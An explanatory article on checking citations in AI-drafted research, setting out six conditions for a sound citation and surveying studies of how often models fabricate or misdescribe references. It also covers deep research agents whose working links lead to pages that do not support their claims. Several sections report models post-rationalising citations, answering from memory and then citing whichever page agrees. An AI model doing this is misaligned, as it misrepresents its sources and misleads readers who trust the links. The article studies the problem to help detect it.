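# Checking citations and source support while an AI drafts research

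## What it takes for a citation to be right

A citation links a statement to a published work that should support it. The reference, which is the bibliographic record of the work (authors, title, venue, year, identifier or address), can be wrong independently of the claim the writer attaches to it. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says that authors should verify their references against the original works or a bibliographic source such as PubMed, and should be able to attest that the works they cite support the statements.

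People broke these rules long before computers wrote prose. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, cites early studies that found wrong names, years and page numbers, and some sources that did not exist. Large language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, now draft research text along with its references. They routinely cite sources that do not exist, an error that used to be rare.

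### From memory and from retrieved text

A language model can produce a reference from memory or take it from a document that a search has just added to its input. Memory here means the statistical traces that training text left in the model's parameters.

When a model writes a reference from memory, it tends to get the reference itself wrong. References follow rigid formats, so a model can reproduce the format without knowing the details. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, and it returned a nonexistent 2010 article with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal's name came from different real publications, and the rest matched nothing. Niimi then checked 100 computer-science references from the same model and found that 17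 matched no known work. Among the flawed references to real papers, those to more heavily cited papers had more details right. Titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts, while co-authors and journal names improved only at around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. This is a small sample from one model, but it suggests that a familiar title and the right first author are weak evidence that the other details are correct.

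When a model works from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation), its references normally point to real documents, and the more likely error is that a document doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that more than 94% of the links in reports by leading commercial models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A model can also ignore the documents, answer from memory, and then cite whichever document seems to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

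*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models fall back on memory in this way. The researchers replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value had not taken it from the passages. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide, and the four larger models put a citation on at least 89% of those answers. The rate depends on how much the fact is changed. For one model it ran from 4.6%, with dates shifted by a few years, to 16.3%, with dates shifted by more than a century, so the figures give only an order of magnitude. Outside such a test, a post-rationalised citation may still help the reader, because the page can state the claim. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model picked the page for agreeing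 with the claim.

### Six conditions

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, separate a bibliographic layer, where the reference may be false, from a content layer, where the citing text may misrepresent a genuine work. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, want existence, bibliographic accuracy and relevance judged separately. A finer division has six conditions, in the order in which a checker runs into them:

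1. The work exists.
2. The reference describes it correctly.
3. The checker can read its text.
4. The text is on the topic of the claim.
5. The text supports the claim as worded.
6. The work is the origin of the claim and not a report of it.

The same example sentence can fail each of these requirements in turn while meeting all the earlier ones. Suppose a draft says, "Nurses on night shifts make 23% more medication errors than nurses on day shifts (Halvorsen and Reyes, 2019)." The finding, the authors and every fault in the versions that follow are made up.

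If the paper does not exist, the reference is fabricated, even if both surnames belong to real nursing researchers and the journal is real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated references in which each field is plausible alone but the combination matches no publication, so a lookup has to match the whole record. A failed lookup does not prove that a publication does not exist. For this reason, Mobini and colleagues searched four large databases of scholarly records, including OpenAlex and Crossref, and labelled the references they still could not match "unresolved".

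A corrupted reference cites a real work but gets one or more details wrong. For example, the paper may exist, but its first author is Reyes and it came out in 2016, while the reference gives a different author and year. Whether a reference counts as corrupted or fabricated depends partly on the matching rule. Niimi matches mainly by title, and so classifies a reference to a machine-learning paper on Switch Transformers as a real work with errors, although it lists Shazeer as first author instead of Fedus. Mobini and colleagues require the first author's surname to be correct, so the same reference would not pass as verified under their rule.

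Suppose every detail is right, but the publisher charges for the article and the free abstract gives no figures. A checker without access to the article cannot tell whether it contains the 23%. The citation itself may be sound, but access belongs in the sequence because nobody can decide the rest without the text. The situation is also common. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, obtained full texts for 57.6% of 992 references. Access matters during drafting too. The working rules for an agent in *DUET* (2026) forbid citing a source that the agent did not successfully read, and a page that failed to load does not count as a source.

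The full text may open but turn out to be a study of night nurses' sleep between shifts that never mentions medication errors. No one could tell this from a title like "Night and day shifts in hospital nursing".

A paper that compares medication errors by shift can still fail to support the claim. It might report the 23% only for night shifts longer than twelve hours, while the draft leaves out that restriction. A search for the number would find it, and a quick look would confirm the topic, but neither would reveal the omission. He and colleagues would label the claim partially supported, because it has a basis in the source but goes beyond it. They distinguish this from a misreported value (13% in the paper, 23% in the draft) and from a claim that the source contradicts. In law, a citation can be wrong only in its page number. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests language models on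 citations with the right case and the wrong page, an error that only a check of the proposition itself can catch.

In the last version, the paper contains the sentence almost word for word, but in its introduction, where it cites a hospital survey from 2011. Halvorsen and Reyes tested a barcode scanner and never compared shifts. The draft's citation is therefore a secondary citation, one that names a work for a claim the work itself takes from another source. A reader who follows it finds the 23% but no data behind it. ICMJE asks for direct references to original research whenever possible, and warns that review articles do not always reflect the original work accurately. Human authors also use secondary citations. *GhostCite* cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that a substantial fraction of citations are copied from secondary sources by people who did not look at the original.

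### Two checks and their verdicts

An existence check tests whether the cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly. A database lookup is enough for this and can also reveal a retraction. ICMJE makes authors responsible for checking for retractions. A support check tests whether the text of the work supports the claim, which requires a person or a model to read it. Each support check covers one claim-citation pair, meaning one statement and one work cited for it, so a statement with three references has three pairs to check.

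Checking whether a source supports a claim requires access to the right text. A database record often includes a link to a free copy, but someone has to open the copy to confirm that the text is there and is the cited work. In an audit by Mocan and colleagues, 93% of the files their tool had downloaded matched the cited work. For the other 7%, a support check would have used the wrong document.

| Condition | What settles it | Verdict if it fails |
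|---|---|---|
| The work exists | Database lookup | Not found; fabricated once a wider search also fails |
| The details are correct | Database lookup | Corrupted reference |
| The text is readable | Opening the document | Not checkable |
| The text is on the topic | Reading; the abstract is sometimes enough | Not supported |
| The text supports the claim as worded | Reading the passage in its context | Partially supported, or not supported |
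| The work is the origin of the claim | Reading, often in a further work as well | Supported at second hand only |

A pair that meets the conditions on topic and wording gets the verdict "supported". The verdict should come with its evidence passage, the sentences in the source that it rests on. A "supported" verdict does not mean that the claim is true, because a draft that faithfully repeats a source's mistake has still cited the source correctly.

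A pair is "not checkable" when the checker could not read enough of the source text to decide. This verdict is neither a pass nor a failure, and existing tools handle such pairs differently. In the fact check of Onweller and colleagues, a claim scores zero if the source contradicts it, if the source does not mention it, or if the matter stays uncertain. The tool of Mocan and colleagues returns "not enough information" whenever it cannot reach a confident judgment from the cited document, and keeps "not supported" for evidence against the claim. He and colleagues count it as a major error to cite a paper on a related topic that never discusses the proposition.

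Much of this disagreement is about how to label a pair when the text doesn't address the claim, and it largely goes away once the checker records how much of the text it has read. If the checker has read the whole paper and found nothing that addresses the claim, the pair is not supported. If it has read only the abstract and found nothing, the pair is not checkable until someone obtains the full text. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) uses a system that returns "not enough information" for the abstract stage when the abstract is insufficient to judge the claim, then looks for the full paper.

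### What "real-time" means

A real-time check runs before the next sentence, section or version builds on the claim, and this timing matters more than speed. Mocan and colleagues' tool takes a median of about 11 minutes per manuscript, which is quick, but it serves peer reviewers and starts from a finished text, when the author has already argued from the claims in it. Suppose the draft about the nurses multiplies the 23% by a hospital's yearly error count, and the abstract repeats the product. Anyone who corrects the 23% later must also correct the product in both places.

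*CiteLLM* (2026) describes a platform that checks references before the user inserts them. It finds candidate papers for a claim the user has selected, confirms that each one exists and is accessible, and compares the full text with the claim.

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents to cite. Even if this happens within seconds, it isn't necessarily a real-time check, or a check at all. Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design because the documents weren't used to produce the answer. The system searches for documents that agree with the claim, and the claim stays in the draft even if a better search would have found a paper that contradicts it.

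## How often AI-drafted references are fabricated or misdescribed

Researchers use two methods to measure how often AI-drafted references are faulty. Some ask a model for references and look each one up, so their rates cover everything the model produces. Others audit the references in papers already posted or published. These audits count only the faults that authors, editors and reviewers failed to remove, and average them over a literature that includes many papers written without a model. Tests of models mostly give rates in the tens of percent, while audits of papers mostly give rates below one percent, so quoting one rate in place of the other is a serious mistake.

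Anyone checking a draft needs to know the base rate that applies to it, meaning the share of references that are faulty before checking. The base rate also determines how many of a checker's flags will be real faults.

### References from memory

Walters and Wilder set the early benchmark in 2023. As Naser recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields, then checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Many of the fabricated references paired real researchers' names with invented titles.

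*GhostCite* tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. It asked them for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science, with author, title, venue, year and type. It looked up only the titles, and counted a reference as fabricated if no title at least 90% similar turned up. About half of the 331,809 readable references failed this test, with rates from 14% for DeepSeek's V3.1 to 95% for a small Tencent model. A manual check of 400 failures confirmed 98% of them, so gaps in the databases explain few of the failures. But the test passes any reference with a real title, even if the authors and year are wrong.

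The fabrication rate also depended heavily on the field the researchers asked about. Averaged across the models, it ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. DeepSeek's model, the best overall, fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in the "other computer science" category. References with more recent dates were more likely to be fabricated. The rate was 28% for those dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025, a year that the models' training data barely covered.

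Naser's own test covered ten small and mid-sized commercial models in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. Naser asked each model for at least eight papers on a topic, with full title, all authors, journal or conference, and year, and told it to cite only papers it was confident exist. Naser then scored each reference from 0 to 100 against three databases, with the title worth 60% of the score and the authors and year 20% each. Counting any score below 80 as a hallucination, the rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. With a cut-off of 65, they ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%.

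The looser cut-off is probably closer to the rate of true fabrication. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real papers. References in that band make up 58% of those the stricter rule counts as hallucinated, and only 6% of the total resembled no indexed work. Most of the references the stricter rule counts as hallucinated therefore seem to be corrupted rather than fabricated.

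Another problem biases these averages in the opposite direction, because Naser's totals include references that the models did not have to recall. In part of the study, the prompt listed candidate papers and asked the models to pick five. This probably explains why the hallucination rate is only 41.7% for the whole sample, but 74.1% for requests for recent work and 55.0% for requests for foundational work. The two higher figures are likely the better guide to references from memory under the strict rule. GPT-5-mini returned only 3,555 references, and picks from the supplied lists could account for about 3,000 of them, so its 11.4% rate is poor evidence about its memory.

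Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for references, because 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite anything contained none. This result shows that the models followed the instruction, but it doesn't show what they do when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

The newest test is closer to real drafting. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference with title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The identifier could be a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. They sorted the answers as follows:

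- verifiable, if the title matched a real paper and an identifier led to that paper;
- a partial match, if the title was real but no identifier led to it;
- fabricated, if four databases contained no such title;
- declined, if the model refused to answer.

Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The figure was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026, though Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may do better partly because their training data runs later. The test may also be harder than ordinary drafting, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, and some of their claims may have no real paper to support them. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and the other studies used older ones.

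The ranking of models by fabrication rate depends on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the answers it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13% while declining fewer than 3% of prompts. The rate across all responses is the relevant one for drafters who can leave a gap where a reference is missing, but those who have to fill it will care more about the rate among answers.

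References to real papers also often contained errors. Among the verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97% and the year in 96%, but the author list was correct in only 52%. Typically the model gave the right first author and invented the co-authors, which fits the pattern in Niimi's smaller sample. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same share of verifiable references, 78% and 77%, but 55% of Opus 4.6's responses were correct in every field, the best result of any model, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.5. Checking only the titles would miss this difference.

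All three of these recent tests included DeepSeek V3.1, so its results show how much the choice of test matters. Its error rate was 14% in *GhostCite* and, in Naser's study, 29% by the strict rule and 14% by the loose one. In the biomedical test, only 45% of its responses were verifiable, and just 22% of those had the right authors. Any of these results could be taken for the model's "hallucination rate", and researchers also use that term in different senses. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), for example, applies "hallucination" both to nonexistent papers and to real papers cited with a wrong year or link. A rate is useful only when reported with the prompt, research field and matching rule used to produce it.

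### References from search

Search should help, because the model can copy a reference it has found, but there are few good measurements of how much it helps. *GhostCite* ran its requests with and without online search and found no consistent effect on fabrication. This is weak evidence against search, because *GhostCite* turned search on together with an instruction to reason step by step, and a model with access to search may not look up every reference.

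*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of which papers models prefer to cite, comes closest to giving a clear figure. The models chose about ten references from a set of records in the prompt. For every model tested, at most 1.2% of the citations matched none of the records. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In individual later rounds, the weakest model's rate reached 2.4%.

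This is close to a best case, because the models were given tidy records and only had to choose among them. A drafting tool that searches the open web may find a page with only a title and one author, and the model may then fill in the rest of the reference from memory, which is where the invented co-authors come from. Topaz and colleagues therefore suggest that retrieval should supply the whole record. The 1.2% figure also counts only citations that match nothing, so it leaves out real papers cited with the wrong year or author.

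Onweller and colleagues found few dead links in AI-written reports. That count isn't a fabrication rate either, because a link can be dead when its page has moved, not only when the model made up the address.

### What gets into papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and from three servers where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

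Zhao and colleagues first searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then picked out items that were not academic works, such as websites, and repaired titles that software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those. But some real works appear in no database, and that was just as true in 2020. So they used the unmatched rate from before language models spread as a baseline, and counted only the rise above it as hallucinated.

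By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. If the trend continued through December, the four collections added 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

The strength of this design is its baseline, which cancels out ordinary errors without anyone having to judge each reference. It works only if the rate of ordinary errors stayed the same after 2022. Some independent evidence suggests that language models are the cause. Papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and the correlation across arXiv subfields was moderate, at 0.44. The method also misses some fabrications. It counts a real title with invented co-authors as a match, and does the same for any title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, although fabricated references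 have begun to appear in Google Scholar too. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which seems fair given these omissions.

The faults are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small fraction of unmatched references (up to 10%) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched grew by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the figures were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Typically, an affected paper has one bad reference in an otherwise ordinary list, so a reader who samples five references and finds them sound has learned little about the others.

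Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. They also estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. In the *GhostCite* survey of 94 researchers, 77% of the reviewers admitted that they do not check references thoroughly, which may help explain why so many fabricated references survive peer review.

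Smaller audits, with faults confirmed by hand, also show a rise from almost nothing. *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations* (Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin, 2026) found that 8 of 127,063 references in papers from 2023 were fabricated. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) covered four conferences on high-performance computing and found no untraceable references in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, spread over 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and Barbre, 2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 papers of a computing education symposium and 17 in the 2026 papers, 2.3% of which contained one.

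*GhostCite* found invalid references in papers from before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot account for all of them. Across eight conferences on AI and computer security, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. These figures include references to real works with badly wrong details. Sixteen assistants took about a month to review 2,530 flagged references and found just over half of them to be valid.

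### Why two audits of PubMed Central disagree

Topaz and four of the colleagues who ran the 26-model test published a second large audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software scanned 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, filtered the mismatches, and searched four databases for the remaining titles. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

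In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 papers in this audit, or about 36 per 10,000, contained at least one fabricated reference. The audit also gives a higher rate for early 2026, 56.9 per 10,000 papers, which must therefore count the fabricated references themselves, at about 1.6 for each affected paper. Reading 56.9 per 10,000 as the share of papers affected overstates that share by more than half. If it is read as the share of references that are fabricated, the result is about 39 times too high, because the software checked an average of about 39 references per paper.

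The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is 0.27%, more than 60 times higher. Timing explains some of the gap, because the *Lancet* figure is an average over three years, and much of that period came before the steep rise. At the end of 2025, the audit's rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references if the average of 39 per paper held. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is still about 20 times higher than that.

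The main reason for the gap is probably that the teams could check different references. HealthDay reports that the *Lancet* team kept only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the rule as a DOI or a PubMed identifier, but Practical Neurology supports HealthDay's account, listing the exclusion of references without PubMed identifiers among the audit's limits. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe the references they flagged this way. The excluded references could account for the whole gap if about 1.1% of them were fabricated in late 2025, which is not implausible.

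The teams also produced different kinds of figures. The *Lancet* audit flags individual references, and the team has to be able to defend each flag because it accuses a particular paper. The team estimated that 91% of flagged references are really faulty, a measure known as precision. Its validation did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without deciding whether any given reference is fabricated. This lets them count cases that nobody could prove individually, but anything that has made real works harder to match since 2022 would also inflate their total.

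Part of the difference also comes from how strict the tests were. In the *Lancet* audit, a reference counted as fabricated only if it conflicted with the record for its identifier, passed several filters against false alarms, and was missing from four databases. Zhao and colleagues required only that the title be missing. Each extra filter protects some honest authors but also lets some fabrications through.

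The *Lancet* figure is best treated as a lower bound on how common the problem is, and the excess estimate as the better guess. Both are open to dispute. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained that the *Lancet* letter gives too little detail about its AI-assisted method, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

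### Which base rate to use

The right starting figure depends on where the reference came from.

| Setting | Fabricated references | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| A 2026 model's memory | About 35% of responses | Even when the paper is real and the identifier works, the author list is often wrong |
| Records that a search has put in front of the model | About 1% | No good figure for wrong details |
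| A finished manuscript of unknown origin | 0.2% to 0.4% of references, or about 2% for SSRN | Wrong details on real works come on top |

For references written from memory, one in three is a reasonable starting estimate. It should be higher for small models, papers from the last few years and narrow subjects, and lower for famous older work. Most of the references are also likely to need some repair, since only 32% of the 2026 models' responses were correct in every field. At these rates there is no point in checking only a sample, and every reference needs a lookup.

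The 1% figure for search applies only when the tool copies its references from retrieved records. Many drafting tools draw on both search results and memory, and the references look the same either way. If the drafter can't tell which references came from a record, it is safer to assume the figure for memory.

At a rate of 0.27%, someone checking finished manuscripts with 40 references each will encounter about one fabricated reference in every nine papers. Literature reviews may be worse. In the *Lancet* audit, their rate per paper was 57% higher than that of other papers, though longer reference lists could explain part of the difference. These figures describe manuscripts in general. When a model is known to have supplied the references and nobody has checked them, the rate for references from memory or search still applies, because formatting and polishing the text doesn't remove fabricated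 references.

Once a checker has confirmed one fabricated reference in a manuscript, the average rate is also no longer a good guide to how many others it contains. In the *Lancet* audit, 246 of the 2,810 affected papers had three or more fabricated references, and one paper on urinary surgery had 18 out of 30. It therefore makes sense to look up every other reference in the manuscript.

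## Why a real reference can still fail to support the claim

Every citation has to be checked for existence, because a fabricated reference can't support a claim. But finding that a paper exists is weak evidence that it supports the claim, because the lookup doesn't compare the two. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references with their PubMed records and found 49.34% fully correct. It describes this figure as an upper bound on reliability, since a fully correct reference can still lead to an irrelevant paper.

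*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited the citations that AI agents attached to their answers on unsolved biomedical questions. One model wrote that mRNA vaccine efficacy remained at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and cited a PubMed number. The number leads to a real article, an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial in its text, so only the PubMed number was wrong.

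Of the 4,863 citations in the audit, 0.7% did not lead to a real paper. Among the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to an LLM judge (a language model asked for a verdict). A judge from a different model family put the share at 10.6%. If these rates hold for the whole set, an existence check would catch about 34 bad citations and miss between 510 and 770. Jeong suspects that real papers cited for claims they don't support do more harm than fabricated citations, because readers trust a link that opens, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

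Checking that a reference exists is more useful as evidence of support when more of the draft's references are fabricated. Suppose half of the real references support their claims. If 35% of all the references are fabricated, passing the check raises the chance that a reference supports its claim from about 33% to 50%. If only 1% are fabricated, the chance rises from 49.5% to 50%. The check is therefore most useful for references written from memory, and it provides very little evidence of support when a search tool supplied the links.

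### Three tests for each citation

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PwC, measured the gap between existence and support directly. They ran 14 models as deep research agents, systems that search and read many sources and write a cited report. The 130 questions came from two public test sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with the links cited for it, and downloaded the pages. Each claim-citation pair then went through three pass-or-fail tests:

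- Link Works: the page opens and returns content.
- Relevant Content: an LLM judge, given the claim and the page text cut to 5,000 characters, finds that both are on the same topic.
- Fact Check: an LLM judge finds that the page supports the facts, numbers, dates and assertions in the sentence, or is consistent with them.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
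| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
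| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The gap is clearest for GPT-5.4. At its rates, out of 1,000 pairs, every link would open, 937 pages would be on topic, and 477 would support the sentence. Checking the links would find none of the 523 failures, and checking the topic would find at most 63. At least 460 would remain, each with a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. A reader who skims the pages would probably accept most of them.

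The other ten frontier models follow the same pattern, with support between 39% and 77%. Their rates of working links are a poor guide to how often their citations support the claims. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are within half a point of each other on working links but 30 points apart on support. Newer versions don't always do better. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, though Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5.

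The figures for the three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) deserve little weight, because these models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions. Each model may also have answered only about 30 questions rather than 130, since every success rate in the paper is a multiple of 1/30 and several of those rates are impossible with 130 questions. If so, all of Pixtral Large's figures come from five reports.

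### More searching, less support

In a further experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make before it wrote its report. They tried seven limits with two models. The share of supported facts changed as follows:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
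| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Someone who monitored only those two measures would have missed the drop in citation support, which was 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.4's decline is uneven. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs at each limit, but the percentages imply a minimum. Opus 4.6's results could come from as few as 49 pairs at 50 calls and 47 at 70. With about 50 pairs, chance could move a rate near 60% by 14 points either way. GPT-5.4's results require at least 98 pairs at 10 calls and 120 at 150, so its drop from 46% to 17% is much harder to attribute to chance.

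Opus 4.6 also scored lower on the main test (54.2%) than at any limit in this experiment, so the questions or settings probably differed. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which an agent with more passages to combine mixes up which fact came from where. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that has read more may write more detailed sentences, each with more facts that could lack support. It may also write longer passages before giving a link, which lowers its score under the scoring rule. Whichever explanation is right, a long search history is no reason to check fewer claims in a draft.

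### How the method could bias the result

Several features of the test probably make support look lower than it is, including how it assigns citations to sentences. It applies a link at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence that has no link of its own. Suppose an agent writes two sentences of general background, then a third with a statistic and a link. If the linked page contains only the statistic, the test records one success and two failures. Some readers would agree with that, since the background has no other source, but the link may have been intended only for the statistic.

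The evidence for a claim can also be in a different source from the one cited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For a substantial share of the other claims, the support was in a different page cited in the same response, and for some it was in a search result that the agent never cited. A test that checks each claim only against the citation right after it counts all of these as failures. They are real faults, because a reader who follows the link won't find the support, but moving or adding a citation fixes them and the claim can stay.

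The same rule causes problems for sentences with several sources. If a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages, neither page supports the whole sentence, so a strict judge will fail both citations.

Fact Check gives a zero when the judge finds that the claim is absent from the page, which is fair only if the judge read the whole page. It also gives a zero when the judge is uncertain, which can only lower the score. Pages behind a paywall cause a similar problem. If pages that didn't open also failed Fact Check, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would drop by up to 6 points, but GPT-5.4's would barely change because only one of its links failed in 2,159 tests.

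The results also depend on how much of each page the judge saw. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, so it could fail a long report as off-topic if the relevant passage came later. The paper states no such limit for Fact Check. If the same limit applied there, the judge would have marked anything later in the document as absent, and the support figures could be far too low. If the judge saw entire pages, there is no such bias, though it could still overlook one sentence in a long text.

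Passing a claim when the page is merely "consistent" with it also raises the figure, because consistency is a weaker requirement than support. A page on hospital staffing may be consistent with a claim about medication errors without giving any evidence for it.

When a source only partly supports a claim, the result can go either way, because the test has only two verdicts. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) gives an example in which a citing sentence says that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease, while the source reports a reduction of up to 50% in some studies. A judge with two options has to either pass the overstatement or fail a claim that has a real basis.

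The judge's mistakes are harder to assess. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't name the judge model or report how often the reviewers agreed with it. Even 100 judgments come to only about seven for each of the 14 models, too few to notice a judge that favours one company's style. If the judge is as likely to fail a sound pair as to pass a bad one, its mistakes nearly cancel out for a model scoring near 50%, such as GPT-5.4 at 47.7%. Opus 4.5 scores higher, so it has more sound pairs to fail wrongly than bad ones to pass wrongly, and the same error rate would lower its score.

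Together, these features make the test more likely to understate support than to overstate it. Some outside evidence supports this. DeepResearch Bench has its own measure of whether a cited page supports the claim, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives its results as 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues drew questions from the same benchmark and got 39% to 77%. The systems differed, so the method can't explain the whole gap, but choices about pairing and scoring could easily account for tens of percentage points.

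Even at a support rate of 78%, more than one citation in five fails to support its claim. Nearly all of those would have a link that opens, so a link check would miss them.

### SourceCheckup and the difference between a response and a citation

SourceCheckup, a test published in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that examined medical answers, is known for a much worse figure of 50% to 90% not fully supported. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a share of citations, but it is most likely a share of whole responses. A response with several statements would naturally be called "not fully supported" if one of them lacked a source, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* also summarises the result in terms of fully supported answers.

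The failure rate depends heavily on whether it counts responses or individual statements. Suppose each response contains seven statements and each statement has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. Then 52% of responses would fail because they contain at least one unsupported statement, even though only 10% of statements lack support. On the same assumptions, a failure rate of 50% to 90% for responses means that only 9% to 28% of statements lack support. Unsupported statements tend to cluster in bad responses, so their real share would be higher, but still well below the share of responses that fail.

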